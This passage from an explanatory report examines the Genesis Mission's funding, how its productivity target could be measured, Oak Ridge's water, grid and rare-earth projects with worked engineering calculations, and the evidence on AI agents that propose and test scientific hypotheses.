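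Almeida makes the same argument about other fields. Models for designing materials or reactors learn from experiments that took decades, and if the groups that produce those measurements close, the models will depend on increasingly old data. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, welcomed the Genesis Mission at a hearing in December 2025 but warned that canceled grants and the firing of scientists would harm it. (Ross put the proposed 2026 cut to the Office of Science at 7%; the department's own document gives 14%.)

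The administration asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion, a cut 16 times the size of the March call for Genesis teams. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, calls the Genesis awards a good thing but worries that they come alongside such proposed cuts. Ramzanali says that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers, and that the NSF has a different role from the Department of Energy's in supporting discovery.

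These are requests, and Congress rejected a very similar one for the Office of Science the year before. The administration's defenders can also point out that the March call equals only about 3.5% of the Office of Science's annual budget. If AI makes scientists much more productive, moving that much money is worthwhile even if some useful projects lose funding. According to Zhang, Gil told the December hearing that AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that a rival country that adopted them first would gain an unacceptable lead. The value of moving the money depends on how much that speed improves science or lowers its cost.

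### Twenty-six problems or a few

Even some supporters think the programme is trying to do too much. IFP observes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26, ranging from designing quantum algorithms to digitizing old nuclear records. The March call added to the confusion by listing 21 topics that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

IFP wants the department to choose a handful of challenges and set numerical targets for them. Some already have them. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, aims to develop reactors in half the time and reduce operating costs by more than 50%. IFP would favor areas where the government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and coordinating the power grid. It is more doubtful about general AI tools and automated laboratories, where private companies are investing heavily.

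IFP also sees a conflict between the challenges and the platform. A team cleaning up nuclear waste needs a model trained on records from particular sites and probably cares little whether anyone else can use it. A platform for all scientists needs common formats, documentation and support, which take time away from any single problem. IFP advises the department to decide which should take priority.

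There are good reasons for a longer list, though. The executive order required at least 20 challenges, so the department could not start with five. Nobody yet knows which fields will benefit most from AI, and small Phase I awards are a fairly cheap way to find out. The laboratories are also in different states, and members of Congress may not vote for a programme that leaves out their state. IFP acknowledges this political problem and suggests letting every laboratory compete for work on the chosen subjects.

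The department could combine the two approaches by starting many small projects and dropping most of them. Its design allows this, because after six to nine months it decides whether each Phase I team may compete for a larger award. This would work only if the department is willing to reject teams and can tell which projects AI has helped.

### How to measure scientific productivity

Productivity is output divided by input. For a car factory, that might be cars per hour of work. For science, the output is hard to define, and the department hasn't been consistent about the input either.

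The first statement of the target referred to the productivity of "American science and engineering". A few weeks later, insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported it as the productivity of science and engineering "investments". In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil spoke of research spending. The later versions suggest output per dollar, which is easier to double when budgets fall. Suppose a program spends $100 million a year and produces 100 useful results. If its budget falls by 13% and its output per dollar doubles, it will produce 174 results. That would meet the target for output per dollar, but doubling the number of results would require output per dollar to reach 2.3 times its original level.

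Output per dollar can rise without any improvement in how scientists work. If half of that program's money produces 75 of its 100 results, canceling the other half raises output per dollar by 50% but loses 25 results.

Counting papers would be the simplest measure of output, and there are good records from before 2025. But language models make papers quicker to write, so the count could double with no increase in what anyone has learned. Under a paper count, the A-Lab would also have received full credit for its "novel materials" in 2023. Citations are a better measure of whether other scientists found a paper useful, but they take years to build up and are higher in large, fashionable fields. Patent counts leave out most basic research.

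Another option is to time a fixed task, such as growing a film or designing a reactor part. This measure is much harder to inflate and suits engineering well, but it can't show whether the task was worth doing. It can also exaggerate the benefit if the task is only one step in a longer project. If simulation takes 30% of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project is only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the project's speed, AI has to help with steps that take up at least half of its time, which in many fields would have to include experiments, repairs and waiting for approval.

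At the December 2025 hearing, Gil proposed to judge the programme by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and how many scientists adopt them. These are sensible ways to check that the department is building the platform, but they don't measure scientific output. Computing capacity rises when a new supercomputer starts, before anyone has used it, and adoption will rise partly because the grants require AI.

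Gil has also given Axios some dated goals, including quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power in the 2030s. It will be much easier to see whether these goals are met than to tell how far AI was responsible, since companies and governments were working on both technologies long before the programme began.

The department does not appear to have published a baseline, the starting figure it intends to double. FedScoop reported that the department was still identifying its measures of success at the time of the December hearing, and IFP was still asking for them in 2026. The annual report to the president must describe "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but the order doesn't require the department to compare them with earlier years or to make the report public. Researchers can reconstruct some baselines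 later, such as papers per dollar, but others will be lost unless somebody records them soon, including how long scientists now spend looking for data or waiting for computer time.

The best measurements so far may come from the projects. The department asks each Phase I team for a "quantitative assessment" of whether AI gives it an advantage. The teams have an incentive to find an advantage, because a good result can lead to an award of $6 million or more. They also have little time, because the department's March schedule made their Phase II proposals due on 17 December 2026, less than five months after it announced the first teams. The department said that date might change.

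A fairer test would compare similar teams with and without the platform. With thousands of applicants, the department could compare those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, provided that reviewers had scored them. But this would measure the effect of the whole award, because the winners would have more money as well as more AI. To isolate the platform's effect, the department could give every winning team the same funding but let half of them, chosen at random, start using the platform six months before the rest. Independent scientists could then judge both groups' results without knowing which teams had used it.

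## The projects awarded in 2026 and their use in energy planning

Each of Oak Ridge's nine Genesis projects has about nine months to show whether AI improves a specific piece of research. Two forecast water conditions, which matter for energy planning because hydroelectric dams need enough water and most other power stations need cool water. Oak Ridge has already published a model of river temperatures, but it came from earlier, separately funded work. The long-range forecasts for the Tennessee Valley, the AI platform for grid operators and the search for rare earths are still goals.

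### How the department chose the projects

A Phase I team builds one research workflow, the whole series of steps from data to result, and evaluates what the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) calls its "potential for AI advantage". Phase II is for larger teams whose approach has already passed such a test. The department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) puts a Phase II project at three to five times the effort of Phase I. That fits the yearly spending, which works out to about $0.7 million to $1 million in Phase I and $2 million to $5 million in Phase II.

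According to MIT's *DOE Genesis Webinar AI Summary* (2026), an AI-written summary of a briefing for applicants, reviewers were to judge scientific innovation, the potential for AI advantage, relevance to the department's work, and the team and its plan. ORNL says its teams will look for four kinds of benefit: faster discovery, better predictions, better experiments and new scientific insights.

The department's slides set no minimum for AI advantage, so the size of any advantage a team reports depends largely on what it compares its AI with. A team could truthfully report that its model runs 1,000 times faster than a detailed simulation, even if planners currently use a simple formula that takes one second.

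The July round drew more than 5,000 applications for 278 awards, according to E3SM, so at most about one in 18 succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. By far the largest award is $60 million for Prometheus, a nuclear energy project at Idaho National Laboratory, which is four times the usual maximum of $15 million. E3SM describes all 278 awards as Phase I, but Prometheus is a Phase II award, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

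On 8 October, the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I awards. One project will build a virtual copy of a fusion device, and another will use AI to help correct errors in quantum computers. The department counts 297 projects in the first year, one more than the total from its two announcements. The extra project is probably a Phase II award described in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*.

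The awards don't include a fixed amount of computer time. Teams had to describe the computers they planned to use, and the department expected more demand for its own computers than it could meet. A long wait for computer time could be a serious problem for a nine-month project.

### Oak Ridge's nine projects

ORNL has announced its nine projects but not their budgets. All nine appear to be in Phase I, which would put their combined value between $4.5 million and $6.75 million. The Department of Energy lists partners for the four projects that its biological and environmental program supports.

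| Group | Leader | Purpose | Listed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Dali Wang | Forecast water availability, streamflow and river temperature in the Tennessee Valley | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Energy and water | Dan Lu | Predict surface water and groundwater across the continental US (HydroORBIT) | Georgia Institute of Technology, Tennessee Valley Authority, AMD |
| Energy and water | Benjamin Sulman | Model chemical and biological processes underground | University of California–Riverside, Auburn University, Berkeley Lab |
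| Energy and water | Kate Borowiec | Help design fusion power plants and their robotic systems | – |
| Materials | Xin Gu | Find rare earth elements | University of Maryland, Pennsylvania State University, Syracuse University |
| Materials | Ying Yang | Develop alloys for fusion plants by linking how a metal is made to its structure and performance | – |
| Materials | Stephen DeWitt | Build custom foundation models for materials and manufacturing (Pipit) | – |
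| Shared AI tools | Prasanna Date | Analyse scientific data with neuromorphic computing | – |
| Shared AI tools | Mariam Kiran | Coordinate network traffic between AI agents and experiments at different institutions | – |

Neuromorphic computers can use much less energy than GPUs because they imitate brain cells, which send signals only when there is information to pass on. Date's team hopes to match the accuracy of conventional AI while using less energy.

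Oak Ridge's share of the funding for the other 32 projects may be small. One of them, on water forecasts for the coming seasons and years, has $750,000 in total. The lead institution will receive about $470,000, according to the University of Maryland's *Can AI See the Next Flood Coming?*. That leaves about $280,000 for four partners, including Oak Ridge, or about $70,000 each if they split it evenly.

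At least three more of the 32 projects concern water. One studies the Delaware River, where reservoirs and groundwater affect the flow. Another, which Berkeley leads, compares the water available in each area with what power plants and data centers will need for cooling.

### Why power plants depend on rivers

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned utility that supplies electricity to most of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. It has dams, nuclear reactors, and coal and gas plants along the Tennessee River and its tributaries. The same water can pass through several dams and cool a reactor on its way downstream.

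A hydropower plant's output depends on how much water falls through its turbines, and how far:

power = density × gravity × flow × height × efficiency

For example, a dam might have a 20-meter drop, turbines that are 90% efficient, and a forecast flow of 500 cubic meters per second. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter, and the acceleration due to gravity is 9.81 meters per second squared.

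Planned output: 1,000 × 9.81 × 500 × 20 × 0.9 ≈ 88.3 megawatts

Output if the flow is 10% lower: 1,000 × 9.81 × 450 × 20 × 0.9 ≈ 79.5 megawatts

The plant is 8.8 megawatts short, or about 6,400 megawatt-hours over 30 days. At $50 per megawatt-hour, replacing that electricity would cost about $320,000. If the reservoir also falls, so that the water drops 19 meters instead of 20, output would fall further, to 75.5 megawatts, or 14.5% below plan.

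Operators can make up for low flow by releasing stored water, but only for a while. Covering a shortfall of 50 cubic meters per second for 30 days takes about 130 million cubic meters, which isn't available later in the year. If too much water arrives when the reservoir is full and the turbines are at their limit, operators have to spill the excess, which they might have avoided by lowering the reservoir earlier.

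Thermal plants, including nuclear and coal plants, use heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Cool water then turns the steam back into liquid. More than 70% of US electricity comes from thermal plants that use water for cooling, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI model delivers river temperature insights, strengthening US energy security*. Warm water cools the steam less effectively, so the turbine produces less power from the same fuel.

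Permits also limit how much a plant can heat a river, because hot water harms fish. In the summer of 2010, TVA ran its Browns Ferry nuclear plant at about half power for weeks because the Tennessee River was too warm.

A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that produces 1,000 megawatts has to get rid of roughly another 2,000 megawatts as heat. If all of that mixes evenly into a river flowing at 500 cubic meters per second, the temperature rise is:

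heat / (density × specific heat × flow) = 2,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 500) ≈ 0.96 °C

Suppose the river is at 31 °C when it reaches the plant, and the limit downstream is 32 °C. The plant can just run at full power. If the flow is half as high, full power would warm the river by 1.9 °C, so the plant has to reduce its output to about half. (Cooling towers release much of the heat into the air, so plants that use them have more room.)

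Low flow can therefore reduce hydropower and nuclear output at the same time, often during a heat wave, when people use the most electricity. Sean Turner, a water engineer at Oak Ridge, says nuclear plants in the region need cool water from upstream dams, according to Hoodline's *DOE's Oak Ridge National Lab's Sean Turner Innovates with AI* (2026). If TVA releases more water in August to keep a reactor running, it has less for hydropower in September.

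### The published river temperature model

Most US rivers have no temperature sensors. Turner and colleagues built a model, RiTHyMs, that estimates a river's temperature each day from the weather, the flow and the surrounding land. It uses a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes the data in order and carries information forward from earlier days. It can learn, for example, that a river full of melted snow stays cold on a hot day in May.

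The team used nine years of daily measurements from about 300 river gauges and tested the model on rivers and years excluded from its training data. The median error was 1.1 °C, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *RiTHyMs Predicts River Temperatures Across U.S. Waterways, Supporting Energy and Water Management*. About half of the rivers therefore had larger errors.

Turner says such models give "better and more transferable results" than the models people have worked on for the past 50 years, but the published accuracy is only about the same as conventional models'. The clearer advantage is that RiTHyMs takes less time and data to build, and its inputs are available for all 2.7 million stretches of river in the continental United States.

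The tests support using RiTHyMs only where there is no major dam or artificial source of heat just upstream, although Oak Ridge's publicity describes estimates "anywhere". The Tennessee Valley has many of both. The researchers are now applying the model to TVA's rivers, where it will have to account for dam releases as well as weather.

The 1.1 °C error also comes from estimating temperatures for past days, when the weather was known. A forecast for next August would have to predict the weather and the flow too. The plant in the nuclear example had only 1 °C to spare, so even with an error of 1.1 °C, a utility couldn't use the model to determine whether the plant could run at full power on a particular day. The model could still help identify the weeks or sites with the highest risk. A utility can easily detect a bad estimate where it has a sensor in the river, but elsewhere someone would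 have to take measurements on site.

### Forecasts for weeks to years ahead

Wang's Genesis project is more ambitious than RiTHyMs because it aims to forecast flow, water availability and temperature as far as years ahead. TVA could use a forecast for the coming weeks to decide how much water to release from each dam. With several months' notice, it could reschedule a plant's maintenance or buy fuel and electricity early. A forecast for the next few years could help it decide how much backup power to build or buy. TVA is a partner in HydroORBIT but is not listed as one in Wang's project, so it is unclear how much its planners have influenced what the forecasts will cover.

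Forecasts made months ahead rely on conditions that change slowly, such as groundwater, soil moisture and the temperature of the ocean surface, because nobody can predict individual storms that far in advance. After a wet spring, for instance, groundwater can keep feeding a river well into a dry summer. The department wants projects of this kind to use AI to give physical models more accurate starting conditions and to build fast surrogates for those models. ORNL and E3SM describe what Wang's project will predict but not its data, which would probably include river gauge readings, weather records and past dam releases.

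Such a forecast should give probabilities, for example a 20% chance that the August flow will be too low to run a plant at full power. One dry August wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, but over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

Collecting that evidence takes a long time. The team can't check a forecast made in October 2026 for October 2028 until more than a year after Phase I ends. It can instead test its method with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods that use only information available at the time. For example, it could train a model on records up to 2014 and use it to predict 2015 and 2016. But 40 years of records contain only 20 separate two-year periods, so even a good score would be quite uncertain.

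A useful baseline is the long-term average flow for the time of year, which TVA can look up for free. Forecasters often compare the two with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast / mean squared error of the average)

A skill score of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than using the average. If the average has a mean squared error of 10,000 and the new forecast has 9,000, the skill score is 0.1. Whether the new forecast is worth paying for depends on how much money TVA could save by acting on it.

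Short-range forecasts are easier to check because the results arrive within days. Northeastern University's *With the help of Northeastern, Tennessee Valley Authority experiments* describes TVA's plan to test over a summer whether an AI weather model predicts extreme rain better than traditional models. However, one summer may have only a few extreme storms.

HydroORBIT, Dan Lu's project, aims to predict rivers and groundwater together, which makes sense because water moves between them. It apparently builds on Oak Ridge's ORBIT weather models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Real-Time AI-Based Water Intelligence* promotes ORBIT for water forecasting, but the scores it cites seem to be the weather and downscaling scores discussed earlier. Those scores don't measure river flow or groundwater levels, so HydroORBIT will need its own tests.

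### An AI platform for grid operators

The grid platform that Oak Ridge co-leads with Argonne, under the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is separate from the nine projects and started before the July awards. It is probably the one the Department of Energy lists as GRID-UNI.

Grid operators have to match supply with demand and keep the power on each line within its limit. When a line fails, its power immediately moves to other lines. Suppose three identical lines each carry 100 megawatts and can safely carry up to 140. If one fails, the other two have to carry 150 each. They may then shut down too, which can start a blackout.

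Operators therefore use contingency analysis to find out whether the grid would stay stable if one component failed. A large storm can knock out several at once, which requires more complex calculations, as Medeiros Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, explains. The number of combinations rises very quickly. Here are the figures for a grid with 1,000 components, if one computer needs a tenth of a second per case:

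| Simultaneous failures | Cases | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | Less than 2 minutes |
| Two | 499,500 | About 14 hours |
| Three | 166,167,000 | About 192 days |

In practice, operators use many processors and skip combinations that are very unlikely. But they can have as little as three hours to make some important decisions, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* (2026). AI could quickly estimate which combinations are dangerous, so that operators need to run the usual physical calculation only on the worst few thousand.

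The laboratories plan to train the model on data from grid control systems, past failures and stress tests. Some of this data is proprietary, and utilities tend to be cautious about new technology. Operators will then test whether the platform helps them with planning, forecasting and decisions. They would probably still make the final decisions. Argonne has already developed an assistant called GridMind that recommends actions and explains them. Pieper, a writer at Argonne, quotes one of its developers as saying that it "doesn't replace operators".

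False alarms are easy to catch, because the physical calculation will show that the grid stays stable. Missed dangers are much harder to catch, since nobody runs the full calculation on cases the AI has marked as safe. One solution is to run it on a random sample of those cases. If 2,000 of them contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.15%, but 0.15% of 166 million cases is still about 250,000. The developers would also need to test the combinations that are most likely in a real storm, such as the failure of several lines that run side by side.

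Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that another AI model, GENCO, has already passed a test on a year of real operating data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. The network in the test had 1,200 connection points. This result is encouraging for the Oak Ridge team, although it doesn't show that operators would make better decisions with such a model.

The department has also been inconsistent about its AI goals for the grid. Its February targets included "at least 10% improvement in electricity cost and reliability", as quoted in Power Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026). Its March slides changed this to "up to 10 percent", which a 3% improvement would satisfy.

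### Predicting where rare earths are

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are important for the strong magnets in electric motors and wind turbines. Xin Gu's project is to look for them in weathered granite. Over a very long time, rain turns some of the minerals in granite into clay and releases small amounts of rare earths, which stick to the clay. Miners can wash them off with a salt solution instead of crushing and dissolving hard rock, though the solution can pollute groundwater. Most production from such deposits has been in southern China and Myanmar.

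The AI would predict which areas of granite are likely to contain such deposits. Useful data would include the chemistry of the rock, the climate, the slope of the land and measurements from existing clay samples. The title describes the AI as "physics-informed", so the team presumably plans to build in what geologists know about weathering. That could help a lot, because a model trained only on examples would have few known US deposits to learn from.

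Mining companies and geological surveys could use the resulting map to decide where to drill, though most holes would probably still miss a deposit. For example, if 100 of a map's 10,000 squares contained a deposit, a model that correctly marked 80% of those 100 and wrongly marked 5% of the others would mark 80 + 495 = 575 squares. Only about 14% of the marked squares would contain a deposit, but that is 14 times the 1% expected from choosing squares at random.

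Drilling quickly exposes the 495 false positives, but the 20 missed deposits could stay hidden for decades because companies have little reason to drill where the map shows nothing. The team could estimate how many deposits the model misses by also drilling a few of the squares the map shows as empty. Before that, it could leave one whole region with known deposits out of the training data and test whether the model finds them. Testing on random samples from every region would be too easy, since the model could do well just by predicting rare earths near known deposits.

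## AI agents that propose hypotheses, and how their proposals have fared, 2025 and 2026

The search for rare earths began with a person's idea that weathered granite is a good place to look. The Genesis Mission also plans AI agents that would propose such ideas and test them. A few AI proposals have passed laboratory tests elsewhere, mostly in biomedicine. But the evidence that AI can write plausible hypotheses is much stronger than the evidence that it can tell which are true.

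### How the agents are meant to work together

The November 2025 executive order called for agents "to test new hypotheses", in a passage that the American Institute of Physics quoted. The Department of Energy also wants agents to develop hypotheses. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes agents built on US companies' best reasoning models.

Bremer, in *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, names the individual agents. Suppose a scientist wants a steel that swells less under the radiation inside a fusion reactor. The work might go like this:

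1. A planning agent splits the request into tasks and assembles a team of agents.
2. A knowledge agent collects papers and measurements on how similar steels swell.
3. A hypothesis agent proposes something testable, such as "this steel will swell less if it contains 0.3% titanium".
4. An experiment design agent plans a comparison of the steel with and without titanium, at the same temperature and radiation dose. It should also state in advance which result would count against the hypothesis.
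5. A simulation set-up agent writes the input files for a supercomputer. For a physical test, a self-driving lab agent turns the plan into instructions for robots.
6. An analysis agent compares the result with the prediction, and the planning agent uses the outcome to plan the next round.

Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of the six steps goes right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, one round goes right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Five rounds in a row all go right only about 21% of the time. Checks between the steps improve these odds, so it matters where in the chain a person reviews the work.

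Bremer's diagram runs from a prompt to results and shows no point where somebody must approve the next step. The slides list "automation" as a goal for the 2026 fiscal year, "closed-loop autonomy" for 2027, when workflows lasting several days are supposed to steer themselves, and facilities that improve themselves for 2028. One goal reads "Expansion of scale [better define this]", so the plan is clearly a draft.

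Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives people a larger role in its system for designing catalysts, according to insideHPC's *AI Agents Drive Autonomous Research at PNNL* (2025). A scientist asks an agent for hypotheses, with the reasoning and likely difficulties for each, and can then revise them. The agent writes a test plan, lists the ingredients and translates the plan into instructions for robots only when the scientist asks. A person still manages the experiment and is responsible for safety. The article suggests that this approach might make research 100 times faster, but that figure is not a measured result.

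### Oak Ridge's work on hypotheses

Oak Ridge does not appear to have published any case of testing a hypothesis that an AI agent proposed. It describes none of its nine Genesis projects as proposing hypotheses.

The closest project predates the Genesis Mission. In *GPU Hours Granted on Hypothesis Generation by Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility*, Wu (2025) announced a joint project by Old Dominion University in Virginia and Tirthankar Ghosal of Oak Ridge. The project received 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, a little over two hours on the whole machine. Several language models, each an expert in a different field, would discuss a topic and propose hypotheses. The researchers hope a mixed group will make fewer consistent mistakes than a single model and connect ideas from different fields.

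The project would then rank the proposals by a measure of novelty that Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University and colleagues developed for published papers. It looks at pairs of journals that a paper cites together and compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

If papers cite two journals together 40 times, and chance would give 100 with a standard deviation of 20, then z = (40 − 100) / 20 = −3. The combination is unusual, so a paper that uses it counts as more novel. z is quick to calculate for thousands of proposals, but a combination that is rare because it is useless, such as soil chemistry with medieval poetry, would also get a very low z. Wu's announcement gives only aims, so it is too early to say whether the ranking identifies good hypotheses.

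Other Oak Ridge work automates the testing of hypotheses. *ToPolyAgent*, which the laboratory lists among its publications, describes four agents that simulate polymers (long-chain molecules) from instructions in plain English. Oak Ridge is also an expected partner in a project led by Berkeley Lab to build agents that set up and analyse simulations for manufacturers. Manufacturers now need help from laboratory scientists to run the department's software.

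Two laboratories, Berkeley and Brookhaven, lead Genesis projects explicitly about proposing hypotheses, and both projects received their awards in July 2026. Berkeley's agents would propose, test and refine ideas about materials in the A-Lab, whose earlier claims of new materials led to a long dispute. Berkeley Lab writes that this "could accelerate scientific reasoning and discovery by 100-fold". Brookhaven plans to connect agents trained on tasks such as reading papers and analysing data into a network meant to generate better hypotheses than today's AI models can.

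### Argonne's agents, from question to result

*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes eleven agents that calculate the properties of metals and other solids by simulating their atoms. It is a complete example of agents at work, except that a person supplies the question.

In one example, a user asks for the spacing of atoms in gold and the energy that holds them together. An administrator agent passes the request to a structure agent, which builds a model of the crystal. Another agent searches the web for an interatomic potential, a formula for the forces between gold atoms. A third writes the input file for the simulation program, and a fourth sends everything to a computing cluster and collects the output. The last agent reads the output and reports a spacing of 4.078 ångströms (ten-billionths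 of a meter) and an energy of 3.789 electronvolts per atom.

The agents can also recover from some mistakes. When the user asked how gold's atoms vibrate, the first attempts to download a potential failed, and then the simulation stopped because the input file contained invalid commands. A reviewer agent read the error messages and corrected the file. The agents then calculated the forces in 192 slightly distorted copies of the crystal, which is tedious work for a person.

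To find a melting point, the system simulates a block that is half solid and half liquid, then heats it until all of it melts. An AI model checks an image of the atoms to see whether the block is half melted, and can order another run at a higher temperature if it isn't. For one nickel–copper alloy, the agents found a melting point of about 1,604 kelvin.

Vriza and colleagues compared the agents with human experts on six materials. The spacings and energies were identical for five of them. For gold–copper, the spacing differed by 0.2% and the energy by 0.018%. (For the average error in spacing, the published text has "below x%", apparently a blank that nobody filled in.)

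That agreement mainly shows that the agents filled in the settings correctly. The experts used the same crystal structures and potentials that the agents had chosen, and the simulation program gives the same answer when the inputs are the same. The choice of potential affects the results more than anything else, and the researchers think a scientist still needs to make it. An agent that picked a poor potential could complete every later step correctly and still report a wrong melting point.

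Argonne publicized the agents in August 2026 under the headline *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026). All six materials in the tests are well known, but the agents could still speed up discovery by letting more people run these simulations, including experimental scientists with little training in computing.

### A microscope experiment that generates its own equations

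The main limitation of the hypothesis learning experiments that Sergei Kalinin led at Oak Ridge was that people had to write every candidate equation in advance. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*, by Kalinin and colleagues at the University of Tennessee, describes a later system that generates the equations from the data. They used it to study a familiar question, how the radius r of a ferroelectric domain depends on the voltage V and duration t of the pulse that creates it.

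The microscope first made five domains with random pulses. Symbolic regression then searched for formulas that fitted the results. This method starts with a population of simple formulas, changes and combines them at random, and keeps the most accurate for their length. Google's Gemini model scored each remaining formula from 0 to 10 for physical plausibility. The system then looked for pulses where the highest-scoring formula was likely to predict poorly, and measured five of them. After ten rounds, it had 55 measurements.

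The statistical score and the language model preferred different formulas:

| Formula | Preferred by | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.0067 V | The usual balance of accuracy and simplicity | 2 |
| r = V (0.00079 log t + 0.0078) | Gemini | 8 |

The first formula does not include the pulse's duration. The second predicts that a ten-second pulse makes a domain about 2.3 times as wide as a 0.01-second pulse at the same voltage. The second also closely resembles the winning model from the 2022 barium titanate experiment. In that model, obstacles in the material slow the domain's growth.

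Gemini had a lot of help, however. Its instructions capped the score at 2 points for any formula that left out voltage or time, so people had already ruled out the first formula. Gemini also received another AI's summary, which described logarithmic growth as a known pattern. The researchers call the score a rough guide to plausibility and warn that it might penalize formulas that are valid in special cases.

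They also checked the formulas against measurements that the microscope made later. On average, the formulas Gemini chose predicted these measurements about as well as those that best fit the earlier data, and their quality varied less. The later measurements weren't a random sample, so this is only a rough test. The system reached a sensible known law without a prepared list of equations. A harder test would use a material whose growth law nobody knows, then check the chosen formula against measurements outside the original range of voltages and times.

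### Drug candidates that worked in cells

The best-known successes come from two systems. Google presented its AI co-scientist in February 2025, and the nonprofit FutureHouse presented Robin that May. *Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026.

In Google's Co-Scientist, agents write hypotheses, criticize them, compare them in a tournament and develop the winners further. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system helped identify existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. The candidates worked in laboratory tests on cells. The paper also reports that the hypotheses keep improving when the system uses more computing time, but this finding relies on automated evaluations of their quality.

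Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear waste, then suggested drugs that might do so. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, in vitro tests confirmed one of them, ripasudil, and found a second promising compound. Doctors already use ripasudil for another eye disease. Robin then proposed an experiment to find which genes the treatment affected. Its analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene that became more active and could be a target for other drugs.

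*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes Robin as the first multi-agent system in biology to combine hypotheses, experimental strategy, data analysis and follow-up ideas in one workflow. People still did the physical experiments and checked the data analysis. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions.

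These experiments tested whether specific proposals were true, which is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion that they sound promising. But the experiments used only cells. The treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia. Many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. A few successes also can't show how well a system chooses what to propose. Judging that would require knowing how many of its proposals failed and how many successes specialists would have had with the same number of tests.

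Google's system has since moved closer to Oak Ridge's kind of work. Schmidgall and colleagues connected it to a partly automated reactor that grows materials from hot gases (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026). The system designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to them. After the A-Lab dispute, chemists will probably want to know exactly how similar it is.

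### Comparisons of AI ideas with other ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran the best-known comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts. They collected ideas about language models from specialists and from an AI system. Other specialists, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated the AI's ideas as more novel on average. These raters judged only written proposals, so nobody yet knew whether the ideas would work.

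In 2025 the group randomly assigned AI and human ideas to researchers, who carried them out. Reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness, and the AI lost its earlier lead. Some ideas that looked original on paper evidently turned out to be less interesting once somebody had tried them. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the comparison is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would propose, but it is still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas.

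Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, could check whether every proposal was true by using two tables that list how well thousands of small neural networks perform. A hypothesis might be that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a certain setting. They could look up the answer instead of running an experiment. They registered most of their main tests in advance, which made it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

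In the first table, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true, so random guesses would be right 11% of the time. When Claude Sonnet wrote ten claims in a single step, 79% were true. The researchers then had it draft 30 claims and choose ten in a separate step, favoring claims it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised the share of true claims to 83%.

True claims are less useful if everyone already expects them. Yang and Shi therefore asked other language models how likely each claim was, corrected those estimates against the table, and scored each run by

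R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the corrected probability. A true claim that the other models gave a 20% chance adds 0.8, while one they gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. If the claims are false, they cost 0.2 and 0.9.

Choosing claims in a separate step raised R by 1.77 per run. With ten claims in a run, the rise from 79% to 83% would account for only about 0.4 of that. The rest would come from choosing claims that the other models rated less likely. The size of the gain is quite uncertain because about ten recurring claims produced most of it. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range was 0.38 to 3.30. They also found no significant gain when they measured surprise against Sonnet's own predictions, collected separately. The score measures surprise relative to other language models' predictions, which may differ a lot from surprise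 to scientists.

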